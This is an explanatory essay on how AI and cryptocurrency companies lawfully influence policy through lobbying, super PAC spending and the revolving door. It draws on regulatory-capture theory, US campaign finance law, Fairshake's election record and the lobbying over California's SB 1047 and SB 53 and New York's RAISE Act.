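# Lawful political influence by leading AI companies: lobbying, campaign spending and regulatory capture

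## What regulatory capture means and which forms of influence are legal

AI companies and their investors take part in politics much as oil, drug and finance companies have done for decades. They employ lobbyists, pay for election advertising, fund research groups, hire former officials and send their own people into government. Most of this is legal in the United States and the European Union. Some of it is also useful, because officials who write rules for a new technology need facts that often only its makers have. The concern is that companies will shape the rules to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense, which economists and political scientists call regulatory capture.

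The AI industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded mainly by the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, favours light regulation and one set of national rules. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from the AI developer Anthropic, favours stronger safeguards. When companies fund both sides, each side can easily call whatever the other wants "capture", so the term needs a definition that does not depend on who is using it.

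### A bad outcome, and an industry that caused it

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The definition excludes successful lobbying for a good law, a bad law that the industry ignored or fought, and failed lobbying for a bad law.

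Companies can influence officials in many ways. They argue their case directly and offer incentives such as donations or future jobs. They can also control the facts, framing or volume of material that officials use to make decisions, which Wei and colleagues call information capture. Cultural capture happens without payment, when officials share a background or social circle with people in the industry, or look up to them. Companies may also work through academics, think tanks and journalists, who then influence the officials.

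Both halves of the definition are hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set the standard that most later work refers to, and they ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- a model of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, with intent, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

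The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter and Moss mention two ways to measure it, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the cost-benefit analysis of welfare economics, but don't choose between them. They ask only that an author state a view and defend it. Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar, adds that any claim of capture depends on what the policy would have been without the industry's pressure. People disagree deeply about what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for it. Someone who expects advanced AI to cause a catastrophe and someone who expects it to cure diseases will judge the same statute differently, even before they look at any lobbying records.

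Causation is no easier to prove. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that almost every rule leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners almost always succeeds. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a US limit on cotton dust in factories, which large textile firms stopped opposing once they had paid to comply. One economist concluded that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. That may be right, but a rule can also survive because the public likes it, or because American institutions make any law hard to change. Documents can mislead too. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come round to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, although it shows only what a lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, not what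 the commission did.

Some well-known examples of regulatory capture look weaker on closer study. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and historians long attributed the decision to the influence of established stations that wanted no new rivals. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume, that a new review of the record found essentially no evidence of this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the band left as it was.

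The requirement of intent is the most contestable part of the standard. Carpenter and Moss concede that it will lead scholars to miss some real cases, but they accept this because they think false alarms are far more common. The case they consider closest to full proof is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the American market for decades, and even there they find the evidence on intent and action incomplete. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, questions whether any case could meet the definition without controversy. That objection is fair for a scholarly standard but weaker for readers of current politics, where people use the word loosely and often to their own advantage. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a rulemaking captured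 when they had not got their way.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter calculate what the public gains from a regulation by subtracting its costs and the harm done by industry influence from its benefits. If a rule brings benefits of $10 billion at a cost of $4 billion, and lobbying does $3 billion of damage, the public still gains $3 billion. They call this weak capture, and the remedy is to repair the rule. If lobbying does $8 billion of damage, the capture is strong, and the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is nearly everywhere and strong capture is rare.

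### More regulation or less

The modern theory of regulatory capture begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. He argued that an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product, and fix prices.

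Stigler thought that most industries would rather have control over entry than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it, while licensing keeps them out. To obtain this control, the industry gives politicians the two things a party needs, votes and resources. Resources include campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers.

Stigler's best-known evidence concerns weight limits on trucks. Every American state had these limits by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served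 only one. This rule is hard to explain except by railway pressure. The wider pattern is weaker evidence, because strong roads can bear heavier trucks and a legislature concerned only with the public would have taken that into account.

The industries Stigler described wanted more regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, as opposed to corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened, left unenforced or abolished. They believe corrosive capture has become much more common than entry-barrier capture in recent decades, partly because so many modern rules on health, safety and the environment impose costs across many industries. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss add that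 when elected politicians loosen rules openly, voters have in some sense approved the change, so it is less likely to count as capture than the same change made by an agency acting on its own.

A strict rule can protect large companies even if nobody designed it to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes an example from Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist: the tests that new drugs must pass in the United States. The tests may well be worth having, but they cost small innovators more than established firms. The banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer but also drove many small ones out of business. Opponents of AI safety bills similarly argue that compliance costs will shelter the leading developers. Dickinson (2026) makes a more general legal argument in *Law Proofing the Future*, that laws written for a particular technology tend to favour incumbents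 such as Google and Facebook, and would rather rely on general law on fraud, injury and contract. Peltzman's examples show that this side effect can occur, but it counts as capture only if the large firms sought the advantage and the rule does the public more harm than good compared with what would otherwise have passed.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

Stigler still had to explain why voters put up with rules that cost them money. According to an essay in ProMarket (2021), he drew on Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little at stake.

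Suppose a rule is worth $200 million to each of five firms and costs 200 million people $5 each, so the public loses the same $1 billion that the firms gain. A lobbying campaign that costs $20 million and raises the chance of adoption by 20 percentage points is worth $40 million to each firm, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four gave nothing.

The public could match that campaign with ten cents a head. But one person's withholding ten cents has no visible effect on the outcome, and if the rule fails, that person saves $5 whether or not they paid. Most people will never hear of the rule, since an hour of anyone's time is worth more than the $5 they would save by reading about it. An industry with many firms can have the same problem. If the billion were divided among 5,000 firms, the campaign would be worth only $40,000 to each, so none would fund it alone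 and all would wait for the others.

The argument predicts a winner only when one side is compact and the other scattered. Stigler noticed this in his data on occupational licences, which raise their holders' incomes. States with many livestock were slower to license veterinarians, which he attributed to farmers, a well-defined group of customers with a reason to object. When two groups of AI companies and investors spend against each other, both have concentrated stakes, so we can't use Olson's argument to predict which will win. It still suggests that the unorganised public may have little say in what the two groups fight about.

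Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, turned the bargain between lobbies and government into a model. They wrote it for tariffs, but its logic applies to any policy that helps an industry at a cost to others. The government chooses policy so as to make this sum as large as possible:

G = aW + ΣCᵢ

Here G is the government's satisfaction with the result. W is the population's total welfare in dollars, including the industry's profits. Cᵢ is the contribution from lobby i, and Σ means the sum over all organised lobbies. The letter a is the weight the government puts on a dollar of public welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. Each lobby tries to maximise Wᵢ − Cᵢ, its members' welfare minus its contribution.

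If a tariff gives an industry $100 million and costs everyone else $130 million, W falls by $30 million. When a equals 1, the government needs at least $30 million in contributions to agree, and the industry will pay it. When a equals 10, the government needs $300 million, which is more than the tariff is worth to the industry, so there is no deal. The deal becomes impossible once a rises above about 3.3. In Olson's example, any contribution would be enough, because five companies gain exactly what millions of people lose and W does not change. Users of the formula have to decide for themselves whether such a transfer is against the public interest.

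Economists have tried to measure the weight. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, fitted the model to American trade barriers in 1983 and found a weight of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions, so a dollar of public welfare counted as much as roughly 49 dollars of contributions. The data still ruled out the possibility that the government cared only about welfare. Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga (2009), in *What Governments Maximize and Why*, did the same for 54 countries and found that the ratio of the welfare weight to the contributions weight ranged from 0.06 in Nepal and 0.16 in Bangladesh to more than 50 in places with almost no tariffs, such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Governments cared more about welfare where more of the population was informed, and less where media advertising did more to sway voters.

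These estimates come from trade policy and rely on inferring a government's motives from the barriers it put up, which is close to what Carpenter and Moss criticise Stigler for doing. Still, they suggest that rich democracies, at least when setting tariffs, do not grant favours for small sums of money.

### So little money

In the early 1970s the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies contribute so little to politics if contributions buy policy worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The AI industry fits this pattern. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That is a very large sum in American politics, but only about a hundredth of one per cent of the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Center puts at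 close to $1 trillion each.

One answer is that contributions buy very little. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, argue that people give for much the same reason that they vote or attend rallies, and give more as their incomes rise. In their review of earlier research, only about one study in four supported the idea that money buys legislators' votes. A common mistake is to credit contributions for votes that legislators would have cast anyway, as when a senator from an oil state takes oil money and votes for the oil industry. After controlling for fixed differences among legislators and among their districts, they found little connection between contributions and votes.

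Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, offer a less comforting explanation. An interest group can promise a legislator a modest contribution and also threaten to fund her opponent. If she gives way, the group doesn't have to fund the opponent, and the records show only the modest contribution. On this account, a study of actual contributions misses most of the pressure on legislators.

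Or policy may be so cheap that small payments bring very large returns. Stigler remarked that a party that charges too much for its favours will lose business to another party, so competition keeps the price near the cost of providing them.

Much corporate political money is wasted if Ansolabehere and colleagues are right, but it may be the best investment a company makes if Stigler is. We cannot tell which from total spending, because a small total is consistent with all these explanations. The evidence on votes also dates from before 2010, when companies could not yet buy unlimited election advertising. And because a floor vote is only the last stage a bill goes through, studies of votes miss the bills that companies kept from reaching the floor.

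### Helping friends, quietly

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), doubted that lobbyists spend much effort on changing minds. In their account, lobbyists choose legislators who already agree with them but have too few staff hours for the many issues they care about. The lobbyists give them draft text, technical briefings and counts of likely votes for free. The legislators then do more on the issue for the same effort, without having been bought or persuaded.

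This explains why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies, which would make no sense if they were buying votes. It also explains why studies of votes find so little effect. Lobbyists' help instead affects which bills get written, which amendments arrive ready to use and which members do the tedious work of moving them along. If a legislator has always opposed AI regulation, her vote against it is not evidence of industry power, but her own bill might never have existed without the industry's staff work.

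Any group can offer this kind of help, including charities and safety campaigners, but companies can usually afford more of it, and they know things that officials do not. Moss and Carpenter cite a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators of a complex industry honestly pursue the public interest but still write rules that favour the industry, because they must rely on it for information. Such rules may sometimes be the best available result, better than either a ban or no rule at all.

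These forms of influence may work better when voters are paying little attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Takeovers matter greatly to workers and shareholders, but most voters ignore them, and managers largely got the rules they wanted. Culpepper attributed this to the managers' lobbying capacity and to politicians' and journalists' deference to their expertise, with campaign donations playing little part. He argued more generally that business wins mainly on issues of low salience, meaning those that voters pay little attention to. When salience rises, politicians have to think about the next election, and expertise counts for less.

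Other evidence is consistent with Culpepper's argument, including the finding by Gawande and colleagues about informed populations. Moss and Carpenter describe a study of American mine inspections in which public attention to mine safety, together with changes in political leadership, shifted enforcement in ways that industry influence could not explain. If Culpepper is right, a company that wants a technical exemption should avoid publicity, and a loud advertising campaign is risky for whoever pays for it. The campaign can draw voters' attention to an issue that the company was winning while they weren't paying attention.

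### What American law allows

Lobbying is a constitutional right in the United States, where the First Amendment protects speech and the right to petition the government. Congress regulates it mostly through disclosure. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms above a low spending threshold must register and report each quarter how much they spent, which issues they lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They do not have to name the officials they met or state which side they took. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying does not have to register as that client's lobbyist. The act also does not cover advertising aimed at the public. The reports can still be used to track trends. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2023,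 with industry hiring 85% of them.

The revolving door, the movement of people between an industry and the bodies that oversee it, is also mostly legal. Former senators must wait two years before lobbying Congress, and former House members must wait one. Many other officials face waiting periods or bans on particular matters, but they may work for a company they used to oversee and advise it without contacting officials on its behalf.

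Campaign finance rules are stricter for money given to candidates than for other campaign money, where they are very loose. A company may not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it may run a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary donations from its staff. The PAC can typically give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. The per-election limit for individuals was $3,500 in the 2025–26 cycle.

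None of those limits applies to an independent expenditure, which is spending that urges a vote for or against a candidate without coordination with any campaign. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on such spending by corporations and unions. The majority reasoned that only the exchange of favours for money counts as corruption, and that independent spending does not lead to it. The majority also held that gratitude and better access for big spenders did not justify a limit on speech. Two months later, a federal appeals court reasoned in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending cannot corrupt, the government has no grounds to limit gifts to a group that makes only independent expenditures.

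That decision created the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, the agency that enforces campaign finance law. Companies that hold federal contracts may not contribute, though their executives may contribute as individuals. The ban on coordination is weaker than it sounds, because candidates often post their preferred messages and video footage on public web pages, where a super PAC can pick them up without communicating with the candidate.

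Donors can stay anonymous by giving to a dark money group, a nonprofit that spends on politics and need not name its donors. Most are "social welfare" organisations or trade associations, which may spend on elections as long as politics is not their main purpose. They may also give to a super PAC, whose reports then name the nonprofit but not its donors. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants *Citizens United* overturned, argues that such spending drowns out ordinary voters. Defenders of the ruling reply that the money pays for political speech, which voters can ignore, and that a government with the power to limit that speech would be tempted to silence its critics.

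Federal bribery law makes it a crime to corruptly offer an official anything of value to influence an official act, but the Supreme Court has read this narrowly. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), it held that a campaign contribution becomes extortion by an official only if he explicitly promises to do or not do something in return. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it held that arranging a meeting or making a phone call for a benefactor is not, on its own, an official act. A company may therefore spend $10 million on advertisements for a senator because it likes her votes, say so publicly, and meet her the following week to discuss a bill, but it may not offer the money in return for her vote.

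Prosecutors tried to apply that line to a super PAC in 2015, when they charged Senator Robert Menendez of New Jersey with taking bribes that included $600,000 from a friend to a super PAC supporting his re-election. The judge let the charge go to trial, which means that a gift to an independent group can in principle be a bribe. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in January 2018 the judge acquitted Menendez and the friend on the counts involving political contributions because prosecutors had not proved an explicit agreement.

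## The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC in 2024

Cryptocurrency companies set up Fairshake, the best-known recent single-industry super PAC, to influence the 2024 congressional elections. The donors behind Leading the Future later copied its design and hired one of its strategists, Josh Vlasto. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as a very large fund that punishes candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules and gives money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

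The industry's main dispute was with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments. Under President Biden the SEC treated many digital tokens as securities and sued companies that sold them without registering. The companies wanted Congress to move most tokens out of the SEC's reach. Four of the eight companies that had given to the industry's super PACs had settled SEC charges or were still facing them, according to *Cryptobros United*, a report by Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes corporate election spending.

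Fairshake registered in March 2023 and worked with two affiliates, Defend American Jobs, which backed Republicans, and Protect Progress, which backed Democrats. By the end of that year the three had raised $84.8 million. According to Blockworks' *Coinbase, a16z boost super PAC donations as US Senate races intensify*, $68.5 million of their money came from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. More followed in 2024, including $25 million from Coinbase in May. By August, Ripple had given the three committees $48 million, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024).

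The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2025) gives the official totals for 2023 and 2024. Fairshake reported receipts of $260.1 million. It spent $40.7 million on independent expenditures, while Defend American Jobs spent $57.8 million and Protect Progress spent $34.5 million, for a total of $133.0 million. Fairshake had $64.2 million left at the end of 2024.

### Porter and Brown

Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for an open Senate seat in California. It spent more than $10 million against her before the March primary. Fortune (2024) reported that, as of June, this was still nearly all of Fairshake's own campaign spending. Porter had said little about cryptocurrency, but Fairshake reportedly saw her as a likely ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the industry's best-known critic in Congress. The advertisements accused Porter of taking campaign money from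 people in the drug, oil and banking industries, and they did not mention cryptocurrency.

Porter came third, and only the top two candidates went through to November. The advertisements probably did not decide this, because she finished about 16 points behind second place. Adam Schiff, the leading Democrat, had also paid for advertisements that raised the profile of Steve Garvey, the Republican he preferred to face in November.

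Sherrod Brown of Ohio mattered more to the industry. He was a sceptic of cryptocurrency and chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which could hold up any bill on it. Defend American Jobs spent about $40 million supporting his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, again on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost by less than four points. Fairshake claimed credit almost at once, saying that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (quoted in White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). But Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day, so Brown lost despite doing much better than his party's presidential candidate. A Republican would have chaired the committee even if Brown had won, because Republicans won 53 Senate seats and did not need Ohio for a majority.

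Few voters choose a senator for her views on cryptocurrency, so a super PAC gets more for its money by advertising on whatever subject hurts its target most. Leaving cryptocurrency out of the ads also keeps the issue's salience low, which helps the industry, according to Culpepper's argument.

Fairshake's network also helped Democrats. Moore (2024) found that it backed industry-friendly candidates of both parties in close Senate races. Its affiliate Protect Progress spent about $10 million each supporting Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, who both won. Democrats in Congress could therefore hope for the industry's financial support as well as fear its spending against them.

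### How one defeat can influence many votes

A fund like this can influence many more legislators than it campaigns against. The industry spends heavily against one opponent, who loses. It then publicly takes credit, whether or not the money decided the race, and keeps enough in reserve to do the same again. Other legislators cannot tell how much the money mattered, so they have a reason to avoid any vote that might make them the next target. If they give way, the industry gets their votes without paying for a campaign. Chamon and Kaplan's model works the same way, except that the group threatens each legislator privately.

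Suppose a senator has an 80% chance of re-election and believes a $10 million campaign against her would cut it to 70%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of such a campaign if she votes against the industry's bill. That risk lowers her chance of re-election by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If voters at home care about the issue and opposing the bill gains her 3 points, she will vote no. If they barely notice and it gains her only half a point, voting no leaves her 1.5 points worse off, and she will do it only if she feels strongly about the bill.

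Her risk also depends on how her colleagues vote. If the industry has $100 million, it can pay for ten campaigns of this size. When 50 legislators vote no, each has a one-in-five chance of becoming a target, which is the 20% used above. When only ten vote no, the industry can target all of them, and each loses the full 10 points. The threat is therefore much more effective against a few dissenters than against a party that votes together. If all 50 expect the others to give way, they may all give way, and the industry keeps its $100 million.

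This calculation depends on the senator's belief that the campaign would lose her 10 points, which may be wrong. If it would lose her only 1 point, her vote loses her only 0.2 points when 50 legislators vote no, and she could reasonably ignore the threat. The industry therefore gains from looking unbeatable even if its advertising has little effect.

### A 91% win rate

Fairshake has advertised its win rate, claiming that 91% of the candidates it backed in 2024 won. A spokesman put the figure for 2026 at about 92%. These rates are very weak evidence of its power, because it spent much of its money on candidates who were going to win anyway.

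If a group backs 50 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance, it should expect 49 wins from the first set and 4 from the second even if its advertisements have no effect. That is 53 wins out of 58, or 91%. To measure the group's influence, we would need to compare its wins with the number its candidates would have won without its help.

White, a critic of the industry who tracks its political spending, sorted the 2026 races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. A win rate also hides this, because it counts a small sum spent on a safe seat the same as a $60 million campaign.

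Spending on safe candidates still rewards loyalty and may bring gratitude or easier access, but it buys the industry goodwill rather than changing who sits in Congress.

### What political advertising does to votes

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) provides the best evidence on whether campaigns change votes. It combines 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical field experiment, a real campaign picks voters it wants to persuade, and researchers randomly select some of them to receive a letter, a phone call or a visit. A later survey, or the vote count in each precinct, shows whether the people contacted voted differently from the rest. Because the selection is random, other differences between the two groups should even out.

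Kalla and Broockman ran the nine new experiments in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. They tested personal conversation because earlier research on turnout suggested it was the most effective form of contact, and the existing evidence on how well it persuades was imprecise. Six of the experiments took place in the last two months of the 2016 general election. The average effect across the nine was also about zero.

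The existing studies gave these averages, in percentage points of the vote:

| Type of election and contact | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, effect measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
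| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to party labels. Close to a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have already heard the main arguments, so one more message changes little. Early messages can persuade people, but the effect fades before they vote. Persuasion is easier in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide their choice. The figure for primaries is uncertain, though, because it is based on seven estimates and its confidence interval includes zero.

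They found one other exception in general elections. Campaigns sometimes changed votes when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked unusually hard to find the voters who would mind it. This takes a lot of money and skill, but a well-funded super PAC has the money and could hire people with the skill.

These results make Fairshake's claim about Ohio hard to believe. Brown needed about 1.8% of voters to switch from Moreno to him, more than three times the upper end of the estimate for late contact. The results don't refute the claim, though, because most of the experiments tested letters, calls and visits, and only two of the late-campaign estimates concerned television. Forty million dollars of support for a challenger is also a much larger intervention than a single letter.

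The industry's record in 2026 broadly fits the experiments. White calculates that its super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of it to back winners, while Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general elections it entered. But the industry also spent about $10 million to stop Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she won both the primary and the seat.

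### The laws that followed

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the industry's biggest success in Congress. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The act requires issuers to get a licence and hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, and many Democrats voted in favour.

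Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, link the law to the dozens of friendly legislators whom the industry had helped elect in 2024. The link is plausible, but most of those legislators would probably have won without help, and the bill would have passed the Senate even if Brown had kept his seat and voted against it. If the super PAC made a difference, it was probably by influencing members who feared its spending or hoped to benefit from it. Vote counts can't confirm this, because they don't record whether a senator supported the bill out of fear or conviction.

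The industry also had support in both parties before the autumn campaign. In May 2024 Congress voted to overturn an SEC accounting rule on firms that hold customers' cryptocurrency, and Biden vetoed the measure. That same month, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader bill that would have given the industry much of what it wanted. Brown's defeat came later, so it cannot explain these votes. But they do not show how Congress would have behaved without a super PAC, because Fairshake already had its fund and Porter had already lost.

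Trump's own position probably mattered more. He had embraced the industry by May 2024 (Fortune, 2024), and Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race. After he took office, the SEC, under a new chair who had advised the industry, abandoned its aggressive approach without waiting for Congress. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the change as radical. The industry had also courted Trump, so his support may partly result from its influence, but not from Fairshake's advertisements. The new Republican majority in the Senate also put allies in charge of the committees and the timetable.

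It is hard to say whether the GENIUS Act counts as capture. Critics thought its safeguards were weak, and its licensing rules may protect established issuers from newcomers, as Stigler would have predicted. But the act created federal rules where there had been almost none, so anyone who alleges capture needs to show that Congress would otherwise have passed a law that served the public better.

The industry wanted the next bill, the Clarity Act, even more. It would have divided oversight of cryptocurrency between the SEC and the smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would have received most of the authority. Supporters said it would finally give investors clear rules, while opponents said it would let the industry avoid serious scrutiny. The House passed a version in 2025. In September 2026 the bill won only 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, with every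 Democrat and four Republicans voting against it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

*The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reports that by then the industry had spent $206 million on the midterms and had regularly threatened to repeat what happened in Ohio. Even Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat facing re-election that autumn, voted against the bill. So did Kirsten Gillibrand, a longstanding ally of the industry. *Crypto Darling Gillibrand's 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill* (Sledge, 2026) reports that she had been urging fellow Democrats to support it only hours earlier.

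Fear of the super PAC does not seem to have been enough on its own to pass the GENIUS Act, since it did not work as well on a later bill for which the industry had spent more. This time Democrats voted together, which left the industry with too many opponents to punish. The Trump family's own cryptocurrency businesses had drawn public attention and made it politically riskier for a Democrat to support the bill. Three of the Republicans who voted no were worried about lending by community banks, so the cryptocurrency industry also faced opposition on behalf of another well-organised industry.

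Two months later Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat. The industry spent about $64 million to stop him, up from about $40 million in 2024, but he won. He had a different opponent this time, but he had also lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a very good one for Democrats. The national mood probably explains more about both results than the industry's money does.

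## State AI safety bills in California and New York

States passed the first American laws on catastrophic risks from AI, and AI companies lobbied over all of them. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it. All three bills cover the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier developers, and address harms on the scale of a biological attack.

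The bills identify these developers mainly by how much computation they use to train a model, usually with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations.

| Version | Who is covered | Safety plan | Incident reports | Outside audits | Liability and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well | Certify the model as safe, or adopt safeguards and a protocol | 72 hours | Only "as appropriate" | Damages; fines of 10% of development cost, then 30% |
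| SB 1047, August 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Publish and follow a protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | Yearly from 2026 | Damages; fines of 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent risk |
| SB 53, early 2025 | Developers of models costing over $100 million | None | None | None | Remedies for whistleblowers |
| SB 53, signed | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow the company's own framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | Fines up to $1 million; no new liability for harm |
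| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Publish and follow a protocol; no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | None | Fines up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | 72 hours | None | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### The fight over SB 1047

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), Wiener's first version of the bill required developers to decide before training a model whether they could rule out that it would help someone cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Developers that could rule this out had to certify it under penalty of perjury, while the rest had to adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the certificates and write safety standards. Three advocacy groups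 sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

Large developers had already promised governments that they would test their models. Wiener wanted to make testing compulsory because nobody could know who would run the companies in five years or how much pressure they would face to make a profit. He also doubted that Congress would act. Google replied that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024). Meta, which lets anyone download its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing models this way if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. It also objected that the bill would require developers to meet standards that did not yet exist,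 according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it shared his aim but wanted the federal government to set the rules. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security, and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understood them. It also warned that differing state laws would slow innovation and that companies might leave California. Two former employees responded in a letter to Newsom that OpenAI claimed to already do most of what the bill required.

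Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener the longest list of objections. It called the bill vague, said the threat of perjury charges would scare founders, and argued that existing law already punished people who built weapons or attacked computer networks. It also thought the bill was unconstitutional, because a state may not burden interstate commerce out of proportion to the local benefit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had already rejected much of this in June, noting that the bill now covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train, and that the tests broadly matched procedures the developers said they followed.

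### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic neither backed the bill nor opposed it outright. In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that some regulation was necessary because companies lacked sufficient incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it saw a substantial risk that the state would choose the wrong safety measures. Its executives had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

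Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own safety plans and that the state punish them mainly for lying about the plans or failing to follow them. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider how good the developer's plan had been when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic promised to support the bill only if the legislature made all the changes it requested.

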